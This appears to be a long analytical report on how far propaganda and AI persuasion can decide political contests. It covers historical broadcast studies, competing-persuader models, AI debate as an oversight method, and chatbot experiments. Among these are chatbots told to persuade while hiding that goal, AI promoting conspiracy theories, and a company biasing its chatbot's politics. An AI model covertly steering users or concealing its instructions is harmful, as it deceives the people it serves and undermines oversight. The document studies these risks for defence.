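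The two researchers disagree less than it first appears. If RTLM accounts for a tenth of the participants, nine-tenths would have taken part without it, and both researchers give local recruiters a large role. Straus also argued that the broadcasts mattered only in a wider context of violence. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011), discussing an early version of Yanagizawa-Drott's paper, noted that an estimate of this kind can't disprove Straus's argument. The study compared villages only within a country where a genocide was under way, so its results can't show what the same broadcasts would have done in peacetime.

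*Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, an article that the American free-speech group FIRE has publicised, raises a different objection, that people in a village with a signal did not necessarily listen. It argues that researchers need to know people's listening habits before they treat having a signal as listening. Random errors about who listened would usually make the effect look smaller than it was. But if hardly anyone listened in the villages with a signal, something else about those villages must explain the extra violence.

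Even if the estimate is right, RTLM didn't achieve this by argument alone. It made clear that the government would not punish people for killing Tutsis or taking their property, and listeners had reason to believe this because the station spoke for the government. The side with the radio station also lost the war to Tutsi-led rebels, who had defeated the army and the militias by late July.

### Television in Russia and Ukraine

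In Russia's parliamentary election of December 1999, only one national television channel, NTV, was independent of the government. About three-quarters of the population could receive it. NTV had taken over transmitters from a Soviet educational channel, so its coverage depended partly on decisions unrelated to the politics of 1999. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) compared places with and without NTV. Where people could receive it, the pro-government party, Unity, did 8.9 percentage points worse, the main opposition parties together did 6.3 points better, and turnout was 3.8 points lower.

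Unity won about 23% of the national vote and came a close second to the Communists. If NTV lowered Unity's vote share by 8.9 points among three-quarters of voters, Unity would have won about 30% without the channel (23 + 0.75 × 8.9) and probably come first. This rough calculation ignores the change in turnout and any changes in how the parties would have acted, but it suggests that a complete monopoly of national television would have given Unity several points more than a near-monopoly did.

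These effects are far larger than those of American campaign ads. Unity was only a few months old, so it had hardly any loyal voters. Kalla and Broockman's explanation of why American voters are hard to move would predict larger effects in such a case. State television was also attacking the opposition's leaders, so people without NTV heard little in their defence.

The main challenge to the study is that some kinds of towns were more likely than others to have NTV. The researchers adjusted for the differences they could measure. They also surveyed voters and found that people who watched NTV were more likely to vote for the opposition than others who had reported the same voting intentions a month earlier. This strengthens the evidence, but people who chose to watch an independent channel may already have been losing faith in the government.

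In 2014, Russian state television reached some precincts in north-eastern Ukraine but not others nearby. Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018), in *Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, found that reception substantially increased the vote for pro-Russian parties and candidates in Ukraine's two national elections that year, when Russia annexed Crimea. They concluded that the broadcasts mainly changed how people voted and had little effect on who turned out. The effect was largest among voters who already leaned strongly towards Russia. It was weaker among strongly pro-Western voters, and to some degree the broadcasts turned them further against the pro-Russian side.

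The same programme could therefore win votes in one region and lose them in another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it persuades 10 of every 100 sympathisers and drives away 4 of every 100 opponents. It gains 3 percentage points where half the population sympathises (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4), but loses 1.2 where only a fifth does (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 4). Peisakhin and Rozenas studied a border region with many ties to Russia, so the average effect they found would probably not apply in western Ukraine. The main difficulty for their study is separating the effect of the broadcasts from the effect of those ties, because reception tends to be best closest to Russia. They adjusted for location, but such adjustments cannot be perfect.

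Croatia provides a clearer case of backlash. Years after the war between Serbia and Croatia, Croats living near the border could pick up Serbian public radio. DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues (2014) found in *Cross-Border Media and Nationalism* that Croatian villages with reception voted more for extreme nationalist parties and had more anti-Serb graffiti. The station was meant for listeners in Serbia and wasn't trying to persuade Croats, so the result doesn't test a propagandist's skill. But it shows that reaching more people can hurt the sender when those people are hostile.

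### Access to other sources, and interest in them

A government that controls its own media may still have to compete with foreign media. Most East Germans could watch West German television, but people around Dresden lived too far from the transmitters. Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, compared the two groups using late-1980s surveys of young people. They found that Western television made East Germans more satisfied with life under communism, apparently because they watched it largely for entertainment. Respondents may not have answered honestly under a dictatorship, but those around Dresden had as much reason to be careful as the others.

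The East German government had lost its monopoly over what people watched, and this may have helped it for a time. The government still collapsed in 1989, which is a reason not to put too much weight on how satisfied people said they were a year or so earlier.

Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested whether access to uncensored news is enough to change people's minds. Because the Chinese government blocks many foreign websites, they offered some university students in Beijing free software for getting around the block, and followed about 1,800 students, with and without it, for 18 months. Nearly half of those offered the software never used it, and almost none of those who did use it spent time on blocked foreign news sites. Access alone did not lead the students to seek out politically sensitive information.

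For a few months, the researchers also let some students earn money by answering quiz questions about stories in the foreign press. These students began reading foreign news and kept doing so after the payments stopped. They learned more about censored events, trusted the government less and became more pessimistic about the Chinese economy. Their earlier lack of interest was therefore not fixed. They seem to have undervalued foreign news because they had never tried it.

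Students passed on only a little of what they learned to their roommates. Chen and Yang concluded that Chinese censorship could survive even if many more people could get around it, because few would bother and those who did would tell too few others. Students at leading universities are not typical of the country, and the study measured their attitudes and plans, which may not have led to action. But people with less education and less time would probably not have been more eager to read foreign news.

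The experiment also suggests that a censor doesn't have to block everything if most people never look for what is missing. But this control is fragile, because an economic crisis, a friend's arrest or anything else that gives people a reason to look could prompt them to do so, as the quizzes did.

### Governments that lost despite dominating the media

In June 1989 Poland's communist government still controlled television and most of the press. It allowed the opposition to compete for 35% of the seats in the lower house and for all 100 in a new Senate. The Solidarity movement won all of those lower-house seats and 99 in the Senate. Decades of official propaganda had evidently not created enough support to save the government once people could vote against it.

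Chile's military ruler, Augusto Pinochet, lost a plebiscite on extending his rule in October 1988, by about 56% to 44%. His government had dominated television for 15 years, but in the last weeks before the vote it gave the opposition 15 minutes a day. *Can Television Bring Down a Dictator?* (González and Prem, 2018) found that exposure to the opposition's broadcasts increased the vote against him. This fits the Russian evidence, in which a single independent channel made a large difference.

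Hungary's election of April 2026 is another such case, although the government never had a media monopoly. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, had governed for 16 years, and Reporters Without Borders had estimated that its allies controlled about 80% of the country's media. Fidesz lost to the Tisza party of Péter Magyar, a former government insider. Magyar had become widely known in 2024 through an interview on an independent YouTube channel. He built a large following on Facebook and toured small towns, so Hungarians who wanted to hear him could easily do so.

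Fidesz won a large majority in 2022 and lost in 2026 with much the same media support, so media control cannot by itself explain both results. By 2026 the economy had been weak for years, a scandal over a presidential pardon had damaged the government, and the opposition had a leader who appealed to former Fidesz voters. Fidesz might have lost by more without its propaganda, but dominating the media did not give it a lead that its rivals couldn't reverse.

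### Propaganda that nobody believes

Some governments spend heavily on slogans that their own citizens mock. The political scientist Haifeng Huang argues in *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015) that such propaganda can work without convincing anyone, because it shows how strong the government is. Only a government firmly in control can make every newspaper print the same phrases and every student sit through the same lectures. People who don't believe the propaganda may still conclude that resisting would be dangerous.

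For this to work, the display has to cost a weak government more than it is worth. Let b be the benefit to a government of looking strong, and let c_S and c_W be what the propaganda costs a strong government and a weak one. If

c_S < b < c_W

then only strong governments will pay for it, and citizens can infer strength from seeing it. If the cost falls below b for both, a weak government will put on the same display and citizens will learn nothing from it. AI makes text and video very cheap to produce, so large quantities of either are unlikely to impress anyone in this way. Compelling people to attend, applaud or repeat the message would still be expensive for a weak government.

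Huang supported the argument with a survey of Chinese university students. Those with more exposure to official political education were no more satisfied with the government, but they thought it better able to keep order and were less willing to join in dissent. This is only a correlation, and students who listen to propaganda may differ from others in many ways. His later survey experiments, in *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (2018), are stronger evidence. They found that heavy-handed official messages can worsen people's opinion of their leaders while also making them less willing to protest.

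An effect like this depends on fear of what the government might do, so it is closer to a threat than to persuasion. It also makes propaganda's apparent successes hard to interpret, because a convinced population may look the same as a frightened one, at least until people can vote in secret, as the Poles did in 1989.

### Why some effects were large and others small

The propagandist's skill is the explanation with the least support. Hitler was one of the most famous speakers in history, but his visits had little measurable effect on the vote. Radio went from hurting his party to helping it within weeks, even though his skill hadn't changed. However, none of the studies compared a brilliant propagandist with a mediocre one on the same channel, so they can't show that skill is unimportant.

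Exclusive control of the channel seems to matter more, especially when voters have weak loyalties. In both Germany and Russia, access to a broadcaster that opposed a party reduced that party's vote. The effect was several percentage points in Russia, enough to decide many elections. But the advantage has limits, and even a media monopoly could not make Poland's communists popular.

Propaganda broadcasts in Germany and Ukraine most influenced people already inclined to agree, and alienated some of those who weren't. It is therefore easier for a propagandist with a monopoly to make supporters more committed, and perhaps more violent, than to convert opponents.

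The effect of force is the hardest to separate from that of other factors, because governments that monopolise the media usually have police as well. Force seems to have mattered most when propaganda aimed to get people to do more than vote. RTLM could promise killers that nobody would punish them, and the Nazi authorities acted on the denunciations that their broadcasts encouraged. Without force, the same broadcasts would probably have achieved much less.

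### From broadcasting to conversation

These cases are a better guide to what an AI persuader would gain from controlling the channel than to what it could achieve in conversation. A chatbot can choose a different argument for each person and answer objections, while a broadcaster has to send the same message to supporters and opponents. In the debater experiments, AI won over many people who had opposed a proposal, whereas Russian television did worst with the Ukrainians most opposed to its message. This comparison makes the AI look better than it should, because few people feel as strongly about a British policy proposal as Ukrainians felt about Russia in 2014. Still, a conversational system might avoid much of the backlash that broadcasts provoked.

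Private conversation also lacks some of the advantages of broadcasting. People who hear a national broadcast know that their neighbours probably heard it too, which helps them act together and makes the government look strong. A chatbot user doesn't know what the chatbot has told other people. In Rwanda, much of the station's effect on the militias seems to have depended on local people who recruited others in person. An AI could hold thousands of recruiting conversations, but it would lack the physical presence and standing of a respected neighbour.

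Chen and Yang's experiment may be the most relevant to the AI assistants people use every day. The students had access to foreign news but ignored it until somebody gave them a reason to read it. An assistant could regularly give its users such reasons by mentioning stories they hadn't asked about, or it could omit those stories and rely on users not to look elsewhere. Neither would require unusual eloquence. The effect of either would depend on whether people have other assistants to ask and who controls them.

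The chatbot experiments took place in countries with free media, where participants went back to their usual newspapers, friends and feeds afterward. That may be one reason the effects faded. If so, the effects might last longer in a country where every other source repeated what the chatbot had said, much as every source repeated the same message to German schoolchildren in the 1930s. Nobody has tested this, and a government that could test it would have little reason to publish the results.

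## What happens when rivals persuade back?

Rivals who persuade back can cancel much of a better persuader's advantage, but only if they reach the same people before they decide and work hard enough to make up for being less skilled. Experiments support part of this. People who hear two AI systems argue over a factual claim judge more accurately whether it is true than people who hear only one, and a short warning has cut a political chatbot's effect by about half. But the competing AIs in the main experiments were equally skilled, so the results don't show what happens when one side is much better.

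The sceptics' argument resembles the "efficient market for power" objection, that people notice an unusual advantage and push back. If one party hires a brilliant persuader, the other party answers, and voters hear both. A government that controls every channel can prevent the answer, but in most elections, lobbying fights and fundraising drives, rivals are free to reply.

### Opinion as a balance of messages

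The best-known account of how competing messages add up is John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In Zaller's model, people first have to receive a message, which is more likely if they follow politics. They then accept it unless they notice that it conflicts with their values. When a pollster asks for their opinion, they answer from whatever considerations come to mind. If someone holds F considerations in favour of a proposal and A against, the chance of a favourable answer is

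F / (F + A)

Suppose a skilled persuader gets six considerations accepted while the rival gets four. Someone who had never thought about the issue now has a 60% chance of answering favourably. Someone who already held ten considerations on each side has a 16 in 30 chance, or 53%. If the rival had stayed silent, the figures would have been 100% and 62%. The rival's reply therefore removes much of the effect, and the considerations people already held remove much of what is left.

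Zaller's evidence came largely from surveys. Early in the Vietnam War, when most American leaders backed it, people who followed politics closely supported the war more than others did, even among liberals. Once prominent politicians had turned against it, well-informed liberals did too, while well-informed conservatives mostly kept supporting it. The model predicts this split when one-sided messaging becomes two-sided, but the leaders may also have been responding to the public.

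Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested competing arguments in experiments reported in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). They first checked which arguments people found strong, then gave adults and students arguments about a plan to manage urban growth and about an extremist group's right to hold a rally. Some participants got one side, some got both, and some got the same argument twice. An argument's strength affected opinion more than repetition did. Strong arguments on opposite sides roughly cancelled out. When people got a strong argument on one side and a weak one on the other, opinion moved toward the strong one, and the weak one sometimes pushed people away from the position it supported.

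So a rival may not be able to make up for weak arguments by repeating them. It could instead try to reach people the better persuader hasn't talked to, and the experiments aren't evidence that this would fail.

### When competition informs the audience

Economists have asked whether competition also leaves the audience better informed. In earlier work, Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica described a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. The prosecutor designs a test that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows how the test works, but each flagged defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60.

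If a defence lawyer can order tests too, the lawyer can order one that clears innocent people among the 60, and the prosecutor can respond with another. Both sides have reason to keep adding tests until the judge knows exactly who is guilty and convicts only those 30, so the prosecutor gains nothing from the original test.

Gentzkow and Kamenica show in *Competition in Persuasion* (2017) that competition never leaves the audience less informed than collusion would, provided that each persuader can add any available information without help from the others. If some can't, competition may leave the audience less informed.

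The model makes strong assumptions:

- Persuaders choose their tests before they know the results, and can't hide or fake them.
- The audience knows how every test works and draws the correct conclusion from it.
- Tests cost nothing, and the audience has time for all of them.

AI persuasion violates most of these conditions. People in the debater experiments hardly noticed which claims were inaccurate, and listeners can't discount an invented fact unless they recognize it as invented. A rival could point out the invention, but this would help only if the listener is still paying attention.

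Even when the assumptions hold, the side with the better facts wins, so a brilliant persuader with a good case loses nothing by facing a rival.

### A contest between unequal persuaders

Economists often describe contests with a formula in which each side's chance depends on its effort and its effectiveness. If the better side's persuasion is k times as effective, and the two sides make efforts x and y, the better side wins with probability

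(kx)^r / ((kx)^r + y^r)

The exponent r, contest sharpness, measures how strongly the contest rewards a small advantage. When both sides make equal effort, the formula becomes k^r / (k^r + 1). The table uses k = 1.5, and its figures for the series assume equal effort and independent contests.

| Sharpness (r) | Equal effort | Rival makes twice the effort | Better side wins at least 3 of 5 | Better side wins all 5 |
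|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 43% | 68% | 8% |
| 3 | 77% | 30% | 92% | 27% |
| 10 | 98% | 5% | Over 99% | 92% |

A sharper contest favours whichever side has the larger product of skill and effort, so a less skilled rival whose extra effort more than makes up the gap does best in the sharpest contest. At any sharpness, a rival facing a persuader 1.5 times as skilled needs 1.5 times the effort to draw level. That is easy against a human, who can hold only so many conversations, but much harder against an AI that can hold thousands at once.

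In the debater experiments, AI's effect was about one and a half times that of the elite debaters, but k would not necessarily be 1.5 if they competed. Hackenburg and colleagues tested the persuaders separately, so no participant heard an AI and a debater argue with each other. A debater who could answer the AI might expose its weakest claims, or the AI might overwhelm the debater's few points with dozens of its own.

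### Which contests are sharp

Persuasion moves few votes, so being better at it only slightly raises a side's chance of winning an election, even though 51% of the vote wins everything. In the earlier example of a district with 300,000 voters, 30,000 AI conversations move the margin by 0.27 points if a third of the switches last. A rival who holds as many conversations but is only two-thirds as effective moves it back by 0.18, leaving the better side with a gain of 0.09 points. If the margin would otherwise be equally likely to fall anywhere between a 10-point defeat and a 10-point victory, that gain raises the better side's chance of winning from 50% to about 50.4%. In the contest formula, this corresponds to a sharpness below 0.1.

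Persuasion is more likely to be decisive when the audience has no loyalties, hears both sides and has to pick one, as in a jury trial or a local referendum on a subject nobody had thought about. The better persuader is even more likely to win such a contest when the audience is large. If each of 1,000 voters independently has a 60% chance of siding with the better persuader, that side almost certainly wins. Real voters aren't independent, though, because a recession or a scandal pushes many of them in the same direction.

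Better persuasion is usually less decisive in fundraising, because rival charities can share the money. A charity that raises 60% of it does better than its rival, but the rival still gets 40%.

A party with a modest advantage will win most contests but still lose some. With a 77% chance of winning each election, it would lose almost one in four, and each defeat would let its rivals undo some of what it had done. To win every time, it would need either contests in which even a small advantage nearly guarantees victory, or victories that make the next contest easier to win.

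### Two persuaders and one audience

In February 2019 IBM's Project Debater, an AI system built for formal debates, argued before a live audience that governments should subsidise preschools. Its opponent was Harish Natarajan, a champion debater. Support for subsidies fell from 79% to 62% and opposition rose from 13% to 30%, so Natarajan won. But he had far more people he could win over than the machine did, because most of the audience supported subsidies at the start. It was also a single debate, and current models are far better.

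More recent evidence comes from research on how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. One proposal is to have two AIs argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. Researchers test this by comparing the debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, which is right half the time.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream beliefs about the disease and half were sceptical. They could question the AIs, which cited sources. When two AIs debated a claim, the share of correct judgments rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single AI adviser, it went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

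The biggest benefit of debate was that fewer judges abandoned a correct answer. Among judges with mainstream beliefs who started out right, about 13% were wrong after a debate, compared with 36% after hearing a single adviser. Even without an opponent, advisers were more persuasive when they argued for the truth, correcting three-quarters of all the judges who had been wrong. But a lone adviser arguing for a falsehood still misled about half of all the judges who had been right.

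*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on obscure scientific and technological subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser produced no improvement. Judges started below 50% partly because the researchers deliberately included many with false beliefs, and even after the debate they did only moderately better than a coin toss. Confidence-weighted votes among small groups of judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Having judges discuss the debate with one another produced no further improvement.

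Greater skill on both sides may even help the audience. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as a lone adviser became more persuasive. If this holds outside the laboratory, a general improvement in AI persuasion would do the most damage where people hear only one side.

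Politics differs from these experiments in two ways. First, Rahman and Carro used the same model on both sides, so neither tested a superior persuader against a weaker one. The most useful next experiment would pit a strong AI arguing for the false answer against a weak AI arguing for the true one. Second, the judges were asked to find the right answer and heard both cases, whereas a voter can stop listening at any time and may care more about values than facts.

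There is less evidence about contests of opinion. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports a study of 83 people. Of those who talked to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, 59% changed their opinion, compared with 31% of those who talked to a balanced one. This fits the idea that people are less likely to change their minds when they hear both sides, but each group had fewer than 30 people. The study also used a single balanced chatbot rather than two rivals trying to win. In the American chatbot experiment on candidate choice, each participant heard from only one candidate's chatbot, so it didn't test competing persuasion either.

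### Whether truth helps the defender

AI can promote conspiracy theories about as effectively as it refutes them, so having the truth on their side may not give defenders an advantage. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each then talked to an AI that argued either for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference in size between these changes was not significant. Participants also rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative and less adversarial.

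Truth had other advantages. When the AI refuted a theory, 16% of people moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it promoted the theory. Refutation also affected what people were willing to say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post and said how likely they were to share it. The share who would post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points after a refutation. It rose by about 9 points when Claude Opus 4.6 or Grok 4 promoted the theory, an increase not clearly distinguishable from chance.

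Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about what they share than about what they believe, because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. If so, true claims have an advantage in public argument that they lack in a private chat. A persuader with a false message would do better to talk to people one at a time, which chatbots make easy.

The same experiments show that a defender can reverse the effect of the persuasion. After the AI had promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, ending lower than before the AI promoted the theory. But the conditions for this rebuttal were ideal. It came within minutes from the people running the study, participants had to stay for it, and it could draw on a record of everything the first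 AI had said. A political rival would have none of these advantages, and the campaign it was rebutting could respond.

Restricting a persuader to true claims also weakened it, but did not stop it from misleading people. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its ability to promote conspiracies fell by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while its ability to refute them barely changed. It sometimes argued against the theory it was supposed to promote. When it did argue for the theory, it relied on facts that were suggestive or lacked context. A rival has to answer such a case by supplying the missing context, because there is no false statement to point to.

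### Labels and warnings

Telling people they are talking to an AI does little to protect them from its persuasion. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure chatbot users know this. In the week before the rule took effect, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a prominent AI label with 1,500 British adults, who discussed a policy with a persuasive chatbot. The chatbot shifted attitudes by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 with it. Nearly everyone in both groups already knew they were talking to an AI.

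A third group saw the same label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and its orders to hide that goal. The chatbot's effect on this group fell to 6.3 points. These participants argued back more and thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot. The researchers revealed the goal, the method and the concealment together, so they can't tell which mattered most. People may have reacted mainly to learning that the chatbot had been told to deceive them.

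A more general warning also works. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before the conversation, some participants read a few sentences explaining that language models can sound confident, that people can instruct them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy, using either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions. The AI nearly always argued against the participant's initial view.

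Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in attitudes by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). They did not significantly reduce general trust in AI. Telling people which side the AI would take made no detectable difference beyond the general warning. The study has not yet been peer reviewed. The average reduction was only about 2 points on the 100-point scale, because the percentage gives a lot of weight to cases where attitudes had moved little. But the British experiment found a similar percentage reduction in a much larger effect, which makes the result more believable.

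Both teams tested people who had just read the warning. A campaign's opponents would have to warn voters before the campaign's chatbot reached them, and people who see the same warning every day may stop reading it.

Longer training is another option. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested an exercise in which people play the part of a language model during its training. The exercise made them harder to persuade, whether the AI was trying to manipulate them or had an ethical purpose. Resistance to both is a drawback, because the public would also resist persuaders with good reasons for change.

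A warning's value depends on whose persuasion it weakens. If it halves the effect of an AI campaign but leaves the human rival's persuasion unchanged, k falls from 1.5 to 0.75. With equal effort and a sharpness of 1, the AI campaign's chance of winning then falls from 60% to 43%, the same as if the rival had doubled its effort. If both sides use AI and the warning halves both effects, k stays at 1.5 and the more persuasive side wins as often as before.

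### AI assistants as defenders

People can't check 37 claims during a 14-minute conversation, but another AI might be able to. *LLM Wardens* (2026) proposes a third-party AI that watches a conversation and helps the user resist manipulation while leaving the decision to them. Such an assistant could find a false statement much faster than a human fact-checker, and it could do so even if the rival campaign didn't know about the conversation.

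Claims that are true but misleading are the hardest to catch. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human and AI raters agreed less about which statements were misleading than about anything else they classified. However, only 51 of 3,563 conversations contained misleading statements but no false ones, so an assistant that caught only false statements would have had something to flag in nearly every conversation that misled people. But a persuader that knew about the assistant could avoid false statements, as GPT-4o did when Costello and colleagues told it to stick to the truth.

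The assistant also has to be good enough to avoid being fooled. Carro and colleagues had weaker AI models judge the same debates as the humans. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. An assistant that runs on a cheap model could therefore be a poor defence against a persuader that runs on an expensive one, even when the assistant hears both sides.

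*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025) found that AI could correct people's beliefs without making them better at spotting falsehoods on their own, so users would probably need an assistant's help with each new falsehood.

### Answers that come too late

A reply can be quick enough if someone has prepared to give it. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested AI conversations with Americans who held conspiracy beliefs in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in 2024 and the killing of Charlie Kirk in 2025. The conversations reduced those beliefs in both cases, and did so more than a fact sheet in at least some comparisons. Evidence was mixed on whether they also reduced belief in other conspiracies one to two months later.

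The side that speaks last may have an advantage. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman found that when competing messages arrived days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the recent one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who had thought carefully about the first message were more likely to stick with it.

If 40% of an effect remains after a month, in line with the one-month follow-up of GPT-4o, a persuader who moves people by 15 points a month before the vote has 6 points left on polling day. A weaker rival who moves them by 10 points the day before still has nearly all 10. To draw level, the first persuader's initial effect would have to be about two and a half times the rival's. In practice both sides can speak late, and voters are harder to move by then, so a side gains this advantage from speaking last only if its rival has run out of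 money, time or access.

An attack just before a vote can leave rivals no time to respond. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, during a legal pause in campaigning, a fake recording circulated in which the opposition leader Michal Šimečka appeared to discuss rigging the vote. His party came second, about five points behind. Nobody has shown that the recording changed the result.

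A response that comes after a vote still matters if someone has the power to reopen the decision. Courts seldom annul elections, but Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election in December 2024, after intelligence documents described a covert TikTok campaign for the candidate who had come first. Romanians voted again in May 2025 and elected someone else.

Late exposure can also hurt the persuader in the next contest. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who had seen the chatbot's instructions wanted stronger penalties for the campaign that used it. That gives a party reason to worry if it has to face the same voters in four years, but not if it expects its first victory to be permanent.

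## Could one actor keep rivals from catching up?

One actor could probably keep its AI models ahead of its rivals' for months at a time, but the resulting edge in persuasion looks too small to decide most contests. A company whose assistant gives advice to millions of people could keep an advantage for longer, because rivals can't gain those users by renting the same model. In experiments, such assistants have steered people's choices, and most of the people didn't notice. Nobody has shown that this works on votes, and a company that tried it would risk exposure.

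### A lead of a few months

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own hardware and train it further, but the best closed models are available only from the companies that built them. The time open models take to match closed ones therefore roughly indicates how long a company could stay ahead of rivals by keeping its best model to itself.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. According to its publication *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, put the gap at about 4.4 months in a September report covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. On 3 December, Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese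 model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

The true gap between open and closed models may be larger. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones and found that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The gap varies by skill, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for hacking. None of these estimates covers persuasion, where the gap may well be smaller. In a shopping experiment described below, two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b, steered people about as well as three closed ones.

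Post-training could widen the gap between rivals or close it. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds*, which reports on *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, quotes the researchers' warning that powerful actors with privileged access to these techniques could gain a substantial advantage. But the researchers also warned that actors with little computing power could use the same techniques on open models, avoiding the big companies' safeguards.

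Running the best open models is still expensive. Kimi K3, an earlier version of the model Raschka tested, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and the setup Mozilla describes uses at least 64 specialised chips. A national party could rent that much hardware, but a local charity would probably have to use a weaker model.

A four-month lead is longer than most campaigns. A British general election campaign lasts about six weeks, and the official campaign before the 2016 Brexit referendum lasted ten. A crisis may be over in days. If rivals always trail by four months, the leader will also be ahead in later elections. So the length of the lead matters less than how much extra persuasion it provides.

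A four-month lead would probably add little. The two versions of GPT-4o in *The Levers* were about seven months apart, and their persuasive effects differed by 3.5 points. At that rate, four months would add 2 points, or about 15%, to the 13-point effect in the debater experiments. In the earlier example of a district with 300,000 voters, 30,000 AI conversations moved the margin by 0.27 points, so a 15% larger effect would add 0.04 points. The rate comes from a single pair of models, but even if it were three times as high, the gain would matter only in an extremely close race.

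Even this advantage would require a company to withhold its best model from the other side. It could do so quietly by using the model for a few months before releasing it, when rivals might not know there was anything to respond to.

### When both sides rent the same model

Equal access to AI would not necessarily make a contest fair. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides use the same AI, the company that built it can still tilt the result by deciding which positions the AI will argue for. This gives the company power over both campaigns, because it can take away any advantage the AI gives them.

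Few companies could keep rivals from catching up. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. The figure covers business software, so it doesn't show where voters get their political information. But firms that build chatbots for campaigns presumably buy from the same companies.

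A campaign would notice if a model refused to argue its case, and could switch to another supplier. It would have more trouble noticing a model that argued for both sides but did so slightly worse for one. Suppose a campaign finds that the model is 3 points less persuasive for the campaign's position than for its opponent's. The opponent may have a better case, so the campaign also has to test both positions with another company's model. If the changes in people's views have a standard deviation of 20 points, the campaign needs about 1,400 conversations for each of the four combinations of model and position to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point bias. At the debater experiments' rate of pay, participants would cost about £16,000. A national party could afford that, but it would have to suspect a bias first and repeat the test whenever the company updated the model.

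Owners and governments have already tried to influence the politics of AI models. *Position* (2026), a paper on how AI safety techniques can help censors, lists China's strict laws on what models may produce and reports of government-aligned models in Russia, Iran, Vietnam and elsewhere. A government that allowed only its own AI assistants would have something close to the broadcasting monopolies of the past.

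The paper also argues that Elon Musk's company xAI deliberately realigned its chatbot, Grok, to promote his political agenda, including claims about an alleged white genocide in South Africa. When Grok began making such claims in May 2025, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed almost at once because Grok raised the subject in answer to unrelated questions, but a subtler bias could have lasted much longer.

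### Covert steering in an online bookshop

The best evidence on covert steering comes from shopping experiments. In early 2026, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search engine or a chatbot. The experiments, reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, used five leading models. The researchers had randomly labelled a fifth of the books internally as sponsored, so about 20% of people would choose a sponsored book by chance.

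| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

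Detection accuracy is the average score across all participants. Each participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

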